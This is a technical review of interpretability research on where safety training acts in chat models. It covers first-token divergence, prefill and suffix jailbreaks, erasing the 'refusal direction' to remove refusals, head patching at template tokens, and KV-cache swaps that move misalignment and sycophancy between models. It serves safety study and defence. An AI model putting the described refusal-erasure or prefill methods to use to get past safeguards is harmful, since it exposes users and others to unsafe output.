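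Part of Bach and colleagues' explanation is that early tokens influence every later prediction. The weights that shape early states therefore receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the last tokens affect only a few. The same argument applies to the prompt, though Bach and colleagues don't extend it that far. The prompt's keys and values feed every prediction in the reply, so training should put even more pressure on how the model processes the prompt.

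They looked for the unfinished training by finding "base-favoured" tokens, to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They counted about 45 of these at the first positions of replies to harmful requests and 35 at later positions, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most were line breaks, brackets, end markers and common words, and few were explicitly harmful.

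These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so wherever the two models differ, the pretrained model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. If training had not changed the probabilities at a position, there would be no such tokens. The counts also come from a mismatched pair, pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and the chat version of the earlier Llama 3.

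An intervention gives better evidence that the late differences matter. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its reply, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each token that the pretrained model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerated the changes made by chat training. After a four-token harmful opening, the rate of harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the small late differences had nothing to do with safety, as Young's analysis predicts, exaggerating them shouldn't help. But the penalty pushed the divergence from the pretrained model to between 6 and 10 nats, a huge distortion, and the benchmarks used to check for damage mostly have short or multiple-choice answers. Some of the improvement could come from the model no longer writing coherent long replies.

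### Reproducing the early change with one layer

If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its reply, a simple change to the model might reproduce the effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze every layer of the pretrained model except the final linear projection, which converts the residual stream into logits. They trained a correction to this layer so that the model's probabilities matched Llama-2-Chat's as closely as possible.

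The correction brought the divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten reply tokens. With the 7B model, the rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 66% to 0%, the same as the chat model's. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well below the chat model's 23.0%.

The correction uses only the pretrained model's final state at each position, so that state must already contain enough information to distinguish requests that call for a refusal from ordinary ones. Chat training could have produced the early change by adjusting how the model uses this information, but this doesn't show that it did. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the crosscoder found, halfway through the network, directions related to refusal that were specific to the chat model.

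Further into the reply, the projection layer captured less of the change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330, which the chat model correctly added up to $694. The pretrained model with the new projection layer copied the chat model's step-by-step style and listed the same amounts, but arrived at $894. The two replies began with nearly the same words, and the important difference was a single digit near the end. A change in style that one layer can imitate can therefore produce a larger divergence than a change in reasoning that it can't.

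### What the divergence curve leaves out

Qi and colleagues' curve starts at the first response token and has no values for the prompt. The model predicts that token from the end of the assistant header, so the spike there could have several origins in the prompt. Training might have changed how the model represents the request over the user's words, what information it gathers at the header, or how its last layers turn that information into a token prediction, and the curve would look the same in each case.

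The low part of the curve shows that the two models make similar predictions partway through a harmful answer, but their internal states may still differ. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted an assistant header at various depths in harmful and harmless replies and trained a simple linear classifier on the internal states at the header. Across several families of chat models, the classifier separated the two kinds of reply with more than 99.5% accuracy, even where the model would have continued the harmful answer. The states at the last ordinary token were much less informative.

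A model can represent that a reply is harmful without acting on it, and a measure based on outputs won't detect this. The classifier may partly be detecting subject matter, since harmful and harmless conversations often cover different topics. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the chat models with their pretrained versions, so the accuracy figures don't show how much of this information came from safety training.

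The very beginning of the reply isn't special either. When Lyu and colleagues interrupted a refusal with a short harmful passage after it had run for a while, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. The models seem to follow the direction of the most recent text, and opening with a refusal keeps them safe mainly because nothing normally interrupts it.

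### From Llama-2 to newer models

The original measurements come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, but behavioural tests have found the same weakness in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that when a reply already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a reply that changed the subject without using one would not have been counted.

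Newer models did not do better in the tests by Bach and colleagues. When the response began with a compliant opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 23.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 85.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 90.1% and Qwen3-8B 96.1%. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) likewise found this vulnerability in the latest open-weight models.

These tests show that newer models still depend on the first tokens of their responses, but they don't show that training changed the models' probabilities in the same pattern. Measuring that requires the full next-token probabilities of the model before safety training, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4. The curve from Bach and colleagues extends the finding to Llama 3.1, an open model, though the curve's tail of 0.5 nats is far from zero.

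One experiment moved the peak in divergence away from the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. The paper compared the trained model with the same chat model before this training, giving both the system prompt that asks for this format. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

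Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the decision influenced the reply as well as labelling it. This fits Young's account, in which training acts on whichever tokens determine the outcome. In an ordinary chat model, those are the opening words, because the refusal phrase is the decision. Ma and colleagues built the decision into the format and, in one version, rewarded the model only for deciding correctly and then giving a reply. Their result shows that the point of greatest change can move, but it doesn't show where that point falls in a reasoning model, whose first tokens are part of its reasoning rather than its answer.

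## The template tokens between the user's message and the reply

A chat model predicts the first word of its reply from the end of the prompt, so research on refusal has focused on the template tokens just before the reply, which papers often call post-instruction tokens. In the conversation about locks, these are the tokens at positions 22 to 26.

The template tokens between the user's message and the reply are a natural place for a decision. They come after the whole request, so attention can carry information to them from any part of it. The question mark at position 21 also follows the rest of the request, but another message might end with a different token. These template tokens never change, so any difference in their states comes from earlier text. *COSMIC* (2025), which looks for signs of refusal at the last five template tokens, gives two further reasons: these tokens pick up less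 of the request's particular content, and by then the model is preparing its first word. The template tokens at positions 12 to 14 come before the request, so they can't hold any information about it.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They averaged the residual stream h over each group, at every layer l and every template position i after the message, and subtracted:

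r(i, l) = mean of h(i, l) over harmful requests − mean of h(i, l) over harmless requests

The 32 layers and five such positions give 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept the one whose removal most reduced the probability of a refusal word at the start of the reply. Adding the direction also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just represent the word "I".

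To erase the direction, they subtracted from each activation x its component along r̂, which is r rescaled to length one:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, erasing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). The experiments covered thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction r erased, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not discuss them because yoga can be dangerous.

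These tests show that the direction matters, but not where in the conversation it matters. Arditi and colleagues read the direction at one template token, but they erased it at every position and layer, and added it at every position in a single layer. They considered only template tokens as places to read it, so the direction they selected had to come from one.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by editing the weights, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without its default prompt and 79.2% with it. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. In Llama-2, then, the system prompt can produce safe replies through some mechanism other than this direction.

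Arditi and colleagues also traced where the refusal signal comes from in Qwen 1.8B Chat. On harmful requests, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last prompt token mostly attended to the user's words. When a nonsense suffix designed to prevent refusals was added, the heads shifted their attention to the suffix and the refusal signal fell sharply. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. In this one small model, much of the information behind the refusal signal at the last token apparently comes directly from the request.

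### Patching the request and the template separately

Leong, Yin and colleagues argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) that safety training leaves models too dependent on the template tokens, a problem they call template-anchored safety alignment. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion, and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

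They began with attention from the last prompt token. For each head and each region R (the user's message or the template after it), they calculated

shift(R) = A(R, harmful) − A(R, harmless)

where A is the head's attention to all tokens in the region, averaged over requests. A head that gave the template 0.30 of its attention on harmless requests and 0.45 on harmful ones would have a shift of 0.15. Each harmful request had a harmless partner of the same length, so length could not produce the shift.

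In all six models, the heads with large shifts mostly shifted attention from the message to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the gain in one region and the loss in the other are not fully independent.

Attention weights do not show whether the information a head collects affects the outcome, so Leong and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a harmful request but replaced the values in some attention heads with values from a harmless request, over either the message or the template but not both. They scored the result by projecting the last token's final state onto the average difference between harmless and harmful requests. This score had separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy on average.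 They did not patch the last token, since that would have changed the score directly.

Patching the template in a small number of heads moved the score far towards compliance. Patching the message had little effect, and in most models the effect remained much smaller than that of patching the template, even with more heads patched.

The user's words still matter despite this result. When Leong and colleagues patched the message, the template tokens kept any information they had received from the harmful version in earlier layers, so the patch tested only the direct route from the message to the last token. The indirect route, through positions 22 to 25 in the lock example, carried most of the effect.

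The heads in Qwen 1.8B that mostly attended to the request don't fit this picture well. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a head can shift towards the template on harmful requests and still give most of its attention to the message. The two experiments also selected heads differently and used different models, and the share of the evidence that passes through the template may vary between models.

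The compliance score is a proxy for behaviour, so Leong and colleagues also had the models generate replies. At every step of the reply, they replaced the values at the template tokens in a proportion of attention heads with values from a harmless request. The harmful request stayed in the context, and the models could still attend to it. The models complied about as often as under specialised jailbreak attacks, or more often, with the largest difference in the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the other attacks best. Refusal in these models therefore depends on the values at the template tokens. All six models answer without reasoning first. In a reasoning model, the reasoning comes between the header and the answer, and the inclination to refuse can still drop at the end of the reasoning.

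### Carrying the template's signal into the reply

Jailbreak attacks have a detectable effect at the same positions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Leong and colleagues built a harmfulness probe for each layer and template token, again from differences of averages. When attacks failed, the probes classified the states at the last few template tokens as harmless in the early layers, but classified many more of them as harmful from the middle layers on. When attacks succeeded, this increase was slight.

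They then tried these probes on the first fifty tokens of the reply. Probes from the middle layers, such as layer 14, still distinguished harmful from harmless replies fairly accurately at all these positions. This made a simple defence possible. While the model writes, the software checks each new token's state x against the probe direction d:

if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd

Here λ is the threshold for calling the state harmful, and α sets the size of the push. The defence strengthens a harmfulness signal that is already present until it triggers a refusal, so refusal no longer depends on the template tokens alone. Leong and colleagues tested it against AIM (a handwritten jailbreak prompt), AmpleGCG (which generates nonsense suffixes) and PAIR (in which a second model keeps rewriting the request):

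| Model | Attack | Compliance without the defence | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The defence works only if the states over the reply still register as harmful after an attack has suppressed the signal in the prompt. The large drops suggest they usually do.

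### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at the next

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmless requests it accepts. It could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or both, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent the two separately, and mainly at different tokens.

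Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the user's message are missing. The model can still read the whole request, so something needed for refusal seems to form at those tokens. They compared the last token of the message with the last token of the prompt, which are positions 21 and 26 in the lock example.

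To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers used the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. They compared the internal states for these mistakes with two clusters, one from harmful requests the model refused and one from harmless requests it accepted. At the last token of the user's message, the mistakes grouped by content, so an accepted harmful request lay near the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by behaviour, so the same request lay near the accepted harmless ones. Among the nearby positions they checked, only the last token of the message sorted both kinds of mistake by content in every model.

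The mistakes are ambiguous. The model may have accepted a harmful request because it had come to classify the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. Both positions would then represent harmfulness, and the later one would just be wrong more often.

To address this, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which reverses the usual answers to harmful and harmless requests. When the request was for a cake recipe, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the message, changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

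The cake example is ambiguous because "No" is both the right answer and a typical word of refusal. For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". It seems instead to push the model towards negative words, whatever the question. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, although adding either one to an ordinary harmless request makes the model refuse.

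The separation is useful because a model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a classifier that reads harmfulness from Qwen2's internal states. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

The two signals look more separate at some layers than at others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the two directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine peaked around layer 12, where the directions were closely aligned, and dropped between layers 20 and 28. The model may therefore have something closer to a single signal near the middle of the network.

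Chua and colleagues also projected successful jailbreak prompts onto the two directions at layer 27. A persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, as Zhao's account predicts, while hiding the request in code suppressed both. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal direction, yet the model complied. Strong activation along the refusal direction in a late layer evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

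Chua and colleagues coupled the two signals by fine-tuning models with a loss that required both to be strong on harmful requests, over the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B then succeeded four to five times less often. The training also included example refusals, so the coupling may not account for all of the improvement.

The finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's message may seem to conflict with other work, which finds the best separation between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the prompt. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mapped the difference between the two groups by token and layer, and found it largest at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the groups were still mixed at layer 4 and moved apart in deeper layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad) likewise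 found that the harm signal at the last token rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones.

These maps are compatible with Zhao's result. A chat model refuses most plainly harmful requests, so a map built from them cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal. A position that holds both signals will separate the groups especially well. Only requests that the model handles wrongly can show which of the two a position represents.

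### Models in which attention runs both ways

Unlike models that write from left to right, masked diffusion language models start a reply with masks and fill them in over several steps. They learn to do this in training by restoring tokens that have been masked at random. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) explains that every token in such a model can attend to every other, so even a marker placed before the user's message can gather information from the message.

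Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for refusal directions in three of these models. They computed candidates at the template tokens on both sides of the message and used a validation set to find the best one from each side. Then they erased each direction at all positions, in all layers and at every step of writing, and counted refusals to 100 harmful requests:

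| Model | No intervention | Direction from before the message | Direction from after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 97% | 4% | 0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98% | 6% | 7% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 26% | 12% | 16% |

Directions taken from the template tokens before and after the message worked about equally well. In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the tokens before the message could not have supplied such a direction. The signal therefore usually concentrates after the message at least partly because of the architecture. The later tokens may still have some advantage, since the best single direction on the validation set came from after the message in all three models. But Shnaidman and colleagues compared only template tokens with each other, so the experiment does not show whether the user's own words would have worked as well.

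In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, erasing the direction only over the prompt produced most of the effect, while erasing it only over the reply had a much smaller effect.

LLaDA's refusal direction had no measurable effect when applied to Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right. Shnaidman and colleagues take this as a sign that the two architectures represent safety differently. The evidence for that is weak, because even two left-to-right models may not use the same direction for the same concept if they were trained separately, as these two models were.

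### Whether training put the signal there

A signal that researchers find at a token position may predate safety training. In the exploratory write-up *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. In each, they took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests and measured how well it ranked new requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was already about 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing.

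The probe was mostly detecting wording. When a language model reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 and recovered only as training continued. A map of where harmful and harmless requests differ can therefore show a clear separation even in a model that doesn't represent harm.

Causal tests gave a different result. Maruyama and Pace found that directions from late pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model's refusals, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger one. Post-training may have connected the signal to behaviour. But it also shifted the model's representations as a whole, so an older direction might work badly in the finished model only because the signal's direction has changed.

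Leong's patching experiments avoid the problem of word cues because they change what the model does. However, they swap states between two requests within one trained model, so they show that this model relies on the template tokens but not whether the starting model already gathered the same information there without using it to refuse.

In their one comparison before and after training, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to accept harmful requests, and its internal judgement of harmfulness barely changed. The fine-tuning seems to have broken the link between recognising harm and refusing, which fits a change at or after the template tokens. But removing refusals need not be the reverse of installing them, and the original safety training may have changed both the judgement and its link to refusal.

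The crosscoder findings are more direct evidence that post-training changed what happens at the template tokens, but they don't show how much of the change arises there. To measure that, researchers have to swap states between the starting model and the trained model, one part of the prompt at a time.

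## Swapping the prompt's cached keys and values between models

Even when the loss covers only the reply, training can change the keys and values the model computes for the prompt, because the reply attends to them. Swapping these keys and values between the starting model and the trained model shows how much of a trained behaviour depends on that change.

### How a loss on the reply trains the prompt

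Consider one attention head while the model predicts a reply token from position t. The head computes a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i from the vector x_i at each position i up to t. The query q_t then gives position i the weight

a_i = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of a key, and the head's output is o = Σ a_i v_i. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to o. The chain rule gives

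∂L/∂v_i = a_i g

∂L/∂k_i = a_i [g · (v_i − o)] q_t / √d

The first line means training pushes the value at position i in the direction that would lower the loss, in proportion to the attention that position receives. If the reply gives 0.20 of its attention to "lock" and 0.01 to "a", the push on the value at "lock" is twenty times as strong. The second line means training makes a key match the query better when its value would help the prediction more than the current mixture does, and worse when it would help less.

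Neither expression depends on whether position i is in the prompt or the reply. Training can't adjust a key or a value directly, but the gradient for W_V contains a term a_i g x_iᵀ for every position the head attended to. The gradient also passes through x_i into the earlier layers at that position.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the same point for a whole model. Suppose the model had separate weights θ_i for each position, and let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The full gradient is

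Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i train a position for its own prediction, and those with j > i train it to help with later predictions. In the conversation about locks, a response-only loss includes only the predictions made at positions 26 to 32. Positions 1 to 25 have no term with j = i, so they are trained only to help predict the reply.

To test whether the later terms matter, Wu and colleagues trained models without them. In one artificial task, the correct output was sometimes the sum of the sines of the ten previous inputs. A small transformer trained normally learned to compute each sine when the input arrived, before any output required it. In one version of the task, its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a model trained without the later terms and 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, small language models did only slightly worse when trained without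 those terms, but the gap was wider for larger models.

In those experiments, the model was also trained to predict the next token at every position. Response-only fine-tuning has no such competing task at prompt positions, so training is freer to use them for the reply. The gradient shows only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to measure how much a finished model depends on it.

### Patching the cache in both directions

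Loos and Eberle answered this question for a set of narrow fine-tunes by having one model generate its reply from another model's cached keys and values. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to each weight matrix. The starting model and the trained model therefore share a tokenizer, a chat template and a cache format, so each can use the other's cache.

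Having the starting model generate a response from the trained model's cache tests whether the changed processing of earlier tokens is enough to produce the behaviour. Having the trained model generate from the starting model's cache tests whether the behaviour survives without that change. Both caches are computed from the same words, so they differ only because of the weights that produced them. The persona swaps by Sun and colleagues were harder to interpret because the replacement cache also encoded the words of the other persona's reply.

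Loos and Eberle patched three amounts of the cache. In the conversation about locks, they would be:

| Level | Entries taken from the other model | What the writing model still computes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt except its last token | positions 1–25 | the last token of the assistant header and the whole reply |
| Whole prompt | positions 1–26 | the choice of the first word, then the rest of the reply |
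| Everything | positions 1–26 and each reply token once written | only the choice of each next token |

The researchers trained three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on twelve tasks each. Four tasks taught conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Another four taught dispositions. Three of these used bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fourth taught sycophancy about geography, and the researchers then tested for sycophancy on other topics.

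The other four tasks taught capabilities. The models learned to turn lines from shipping manifests into records, parse English sentences into labelled trees, and transcribe Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols. The record format and the labels appeared only in the training data, so the models couldn't infer them from the prompt. For each combination of task, model, direction and level, the researchers sampled 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 test prompts.

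### Which behaviours move with the cache

Conventions and dispositions mostly moved with the cache, while capabilities mostly stayed with the weights that the model used to write the reply:

| | The trained model relies on its own cache | The trained model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The cache is enough for the starting model to show the behaviour** | German, lowercase, refusing harmless requests, step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, misalignment, sycophancy | step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
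| **The cache is not enough** | misalignment in the Qwen models, with the last prompt token left unpatched | record extraction, sentence parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

In the test for the medical-advice model, the starting Qwen2.5 never gave a misaligned answer, while the fine-tuned version gave one 7.2% of the time. The starting model gave one 4.8% of the time when all its cached keys and values came from the fine-tuned version. Swapping the cache therefore reproduced about two thirds of the effect, though the rates are low and depend on another language model's grading.

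The table simplifies some results. Lowercase writing in Qwen2.5 moved only partway in both directions, with the starting model reaching about 48%. Llama's step-by-step reasoning was hard to remove, partly because the starting model already did it fairly often. Sycophancy depended on how much of the cache the researchers patched. Phonetic transcription partly carried over to the starting model.

Two of the capabilities, record extraction and sentence parsing, declined when the trained model used the starting model's cache for everything, including its own reply. In sentence parsing, 17% to 41% of those replies became loops of repeated labels or brackets, so part of the drop comes from the mixture of models no longer working properly. Such loops were rare in the other conditions, and a language model that graded a subset of the tasks for coherence gave patched and unpatched replies similar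 grades.

The starting model can already follow all four conventions when a prompt asks for them. It can write German, for example, so the changed cache only has to trigger that behavior, much as an instruction would. Loos and Eberle compare this to learned steering. The cache may also only need to start some conventions, since almost any language model will continue in German after one German sentence. The starting model doesn't know the labels for the parsing task, however, and the trained model's cache apparently doesn't supply them.

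The capability result applies to caches produced by ordinary fine-tuning, but a cache can carry more capability than that. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained cached keys and values directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

### Patching one token at a time

To find which positions matter, Loos and Eberle patched the first k cache entries and increased k one token at a time. They used teacher forcing on replies written by the model that supplied the cache, and scored how close the patched model's predictions were to those of each unpatched model:

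s = D_B / (D_F + D_B)

D_B is the average KL divergence from the patched predictions to the starting model's, and D_F is the average divergence to the trained model's. The score is 0 when the patched predictions match the starting model and 1 when they match the trained model. If D_B is 0.9 and D_F is 0.1, then s = 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9. The score measures only relative distance, so predictions with a divergence of 0.05 from both models score 0.5, as do predictions with a divergence of 3 from both.

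In Qwen2.5, the starting model's predictions moved quickly towards the trained model's as the patch covered the system prompt. This was clearest for German, lowercase writing, step-by-step reasoning and the misalignment learned from sports and financial advice. Some of the largest jumps came at template tokens and at the tokens that spell "Qwen" in the default system prompt. Extending the patch across the user's message usually changed little. Patching the template tokens after the message, especially the last one, shifted the predictions further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions.

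Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, nearly all of the change came after the user's message, over the last nine tokens of the prompt, which include the assistant header and an empty pair of thinking markers. With the cache patched to the end of the user's message, the starting model's score was still only 0.02 to 0.17.

These positions hold the same tokens in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning therefore stores behaviour there. This is plausible because gradients passing through a token that never changes can add up over thousands of examples, whereas the words of the user's message differ each time. A behaviour stored this way might weaken when the system prompt changes.

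The sweep always runs left to right, which complicates the comparison between positions. If the system prompt and the user's message carry the same information, the system prompt will seem to account for all of it. Patching the system prompt also changes what the writing model computes over the message, since the message attends to the system prompt. A flat stretch over the message therefore shows only that patching it added little once everything before it had been patched. Patching the message alone could still have had an effect.

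### How the training recipe changes the result

The main experiments used one fairly gentle recipe, and the trained model's reliance on its cache turned out to depend heavily on it. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to reply in German at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They then had the trained model write over the starting model's cache, with all but the last prompt token patched:

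| Training method | Learning rate | Replies in German over the starting model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 (the main experiments) | 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| All weights | 0.000001 | 0% |
| All weights | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| All weights | 0.00003 | 97% |

In the other direction, the LoRA models' caches made the starting model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at all these rates. Stronger LoRA training therefore seems to have added a second route to the behaviour, through the weights that write the reply, without removing the route through the cache. The model with all its weights trained at the highest rate almost always answered in German itself, but its cache made the starting model do so only 21% of the time.

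The results for dispositions also depended on the training recipe. When all the weights were trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, models using the starting model's prompt cache were still sycophantic in 45% to 80% of replies, compared with 9% to 24% for LoRA. Prompt caches from models trained this way produced at most 1% misalignment in the starting model, compared with 5% to 8% in the trained models themselves. Misalignment still mostly disappeared when the trained models used the starting model's prompt cache, so it seems to have required both the trained model's cache and its new weights.

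The capability results were more stable. Even at a LoRA learning rate of 0.0001, the trained model's cache never let the starting model extract records or parse sentences correctly.

The division between conventions and capabilities is therefore clearest for light fine-tuning. Developers usually post-train chat models with much more data and more varied goals. The sweep over learning rates gives no reason to expect the conventions of such models to depend on the cache alone. The three starting models were already aligned, and the experiments do not show where that original alignment lies.

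### Sharing caches between models in practice

Engineers have run similar swaps to save computing time. When several versions of a model are run on the same documents, each version normally has to process them from scratch. Reusing one version's cache in another avoids this, and the resulting changes in accuracy show how much the second version depends on its own processing of the text.

The losses are small when the two models differ only by a light adapter. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) trained two LoRA adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, one for school mathematics and one for answering questions about supplied documents. Each trained model then answered using the starting model's cache, so its adapter acted only on the last prompt token and the reply. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 54.4% with the trained model's own cache to 49.8% with the starting model's.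 The starting model without an adapter scored 8.4%.

By those figures, the mathematics adapter kept 90% of its gain without having processed the question. The 8.4% is probably too low, since the starting model hit the length limit on every problem. The loss was 3.0 points with a higher limit and 0.8 points for a second adapter, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. For document questions, there was no loss at 700 tokens of context, but the loss was 6.6 points at 2,000 tokens and 4.5 points at 8,000.

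The swap also affected the length of the replies. With the starting model's cache, 30% of the mathematics answers ran into the length limit, compared with 15%. Rajput doesn't establish the cause, but we would expect this if the adapter's shorter style depended on the prompt cache more than its arithmetic did.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DroidSpeak*, got much worse results with eight pairs of models, each made up of either a foundation model and its fine-tune or two fine-tunes of the same foundation model. In most pairs, the better model lost more than half of its score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, when it used the weaker model's cache for the whole prompt. Rajput took the document questions from the same benchmark, so the subject matter doesn't explain the gap. The models in Liu's pairs probably differed more from each other than Rajput's did, and the receiving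 model didn't itself process even the last prompt token.

Most of the incompatibility came from a few layers. When Liu and colleagues reused the cache of one layer at a time and recomputed the rest, the score fell by more than a tenth for only about 11% of layers. These layers differed between model pairs but were fairly consistent across inputs. Recomputing a small set of layers was enough to preserve quality.

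The largest models tested this way come from successive commercial releases. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models the caches of their predecessors. Each prompt contained a long list of labelled entries, with an instruction to return only the one requested. At 32,000 tokens, the score of the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 rose from 86% to 91% when it used GLM-5.2's cache, while the score of an updated Qwen3-30B fell from 55% to 13%. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested five pairs of sibling models and also found that moving caches directly between them changed their answers.

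In one of Tao's comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a purely pretrained model with 284 billion parameters, scored 0% on the retrieval task because it typically restated the question. When it used the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had ordinary post-training, it scored 91% at 2,000 tokens and 35% at 32,000. The receiving model processed the question with its own weights in every case. The cached part included the instruction to return only the value, so the post-trained model's processing of that instruction seems to have been enough to change how the pretrained model answered.

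This is the best evidence that the results for conventions extend beyond small LoRA fine-tunes, although it covers only one simple task with one-token answers. The Qwen3 pair shows that the way a model answers doesn't always transfer with the cache. The older model scored 0% because it started by thinking aloud and reached its eight-token limit. The newer model, using the same cache, answered correctly 80% of the time with a 512-token limit, so it mostly didn't pick up that habit.

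Swapping caches can change a model's safety behaviour, which retrieval tests don't measure. Loos and Eberle describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models used their base models' caches. Most of the models tested became more harmful, and reusing the values had a worse effect than reusing the keys. So part of ordinary safety behaviour seems to depend on how the trained model processes earlier tokens. The same kind of swap removed emergent misalignment in Loos and Eberle's fine-tuned models, so sharing a cache can remove both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

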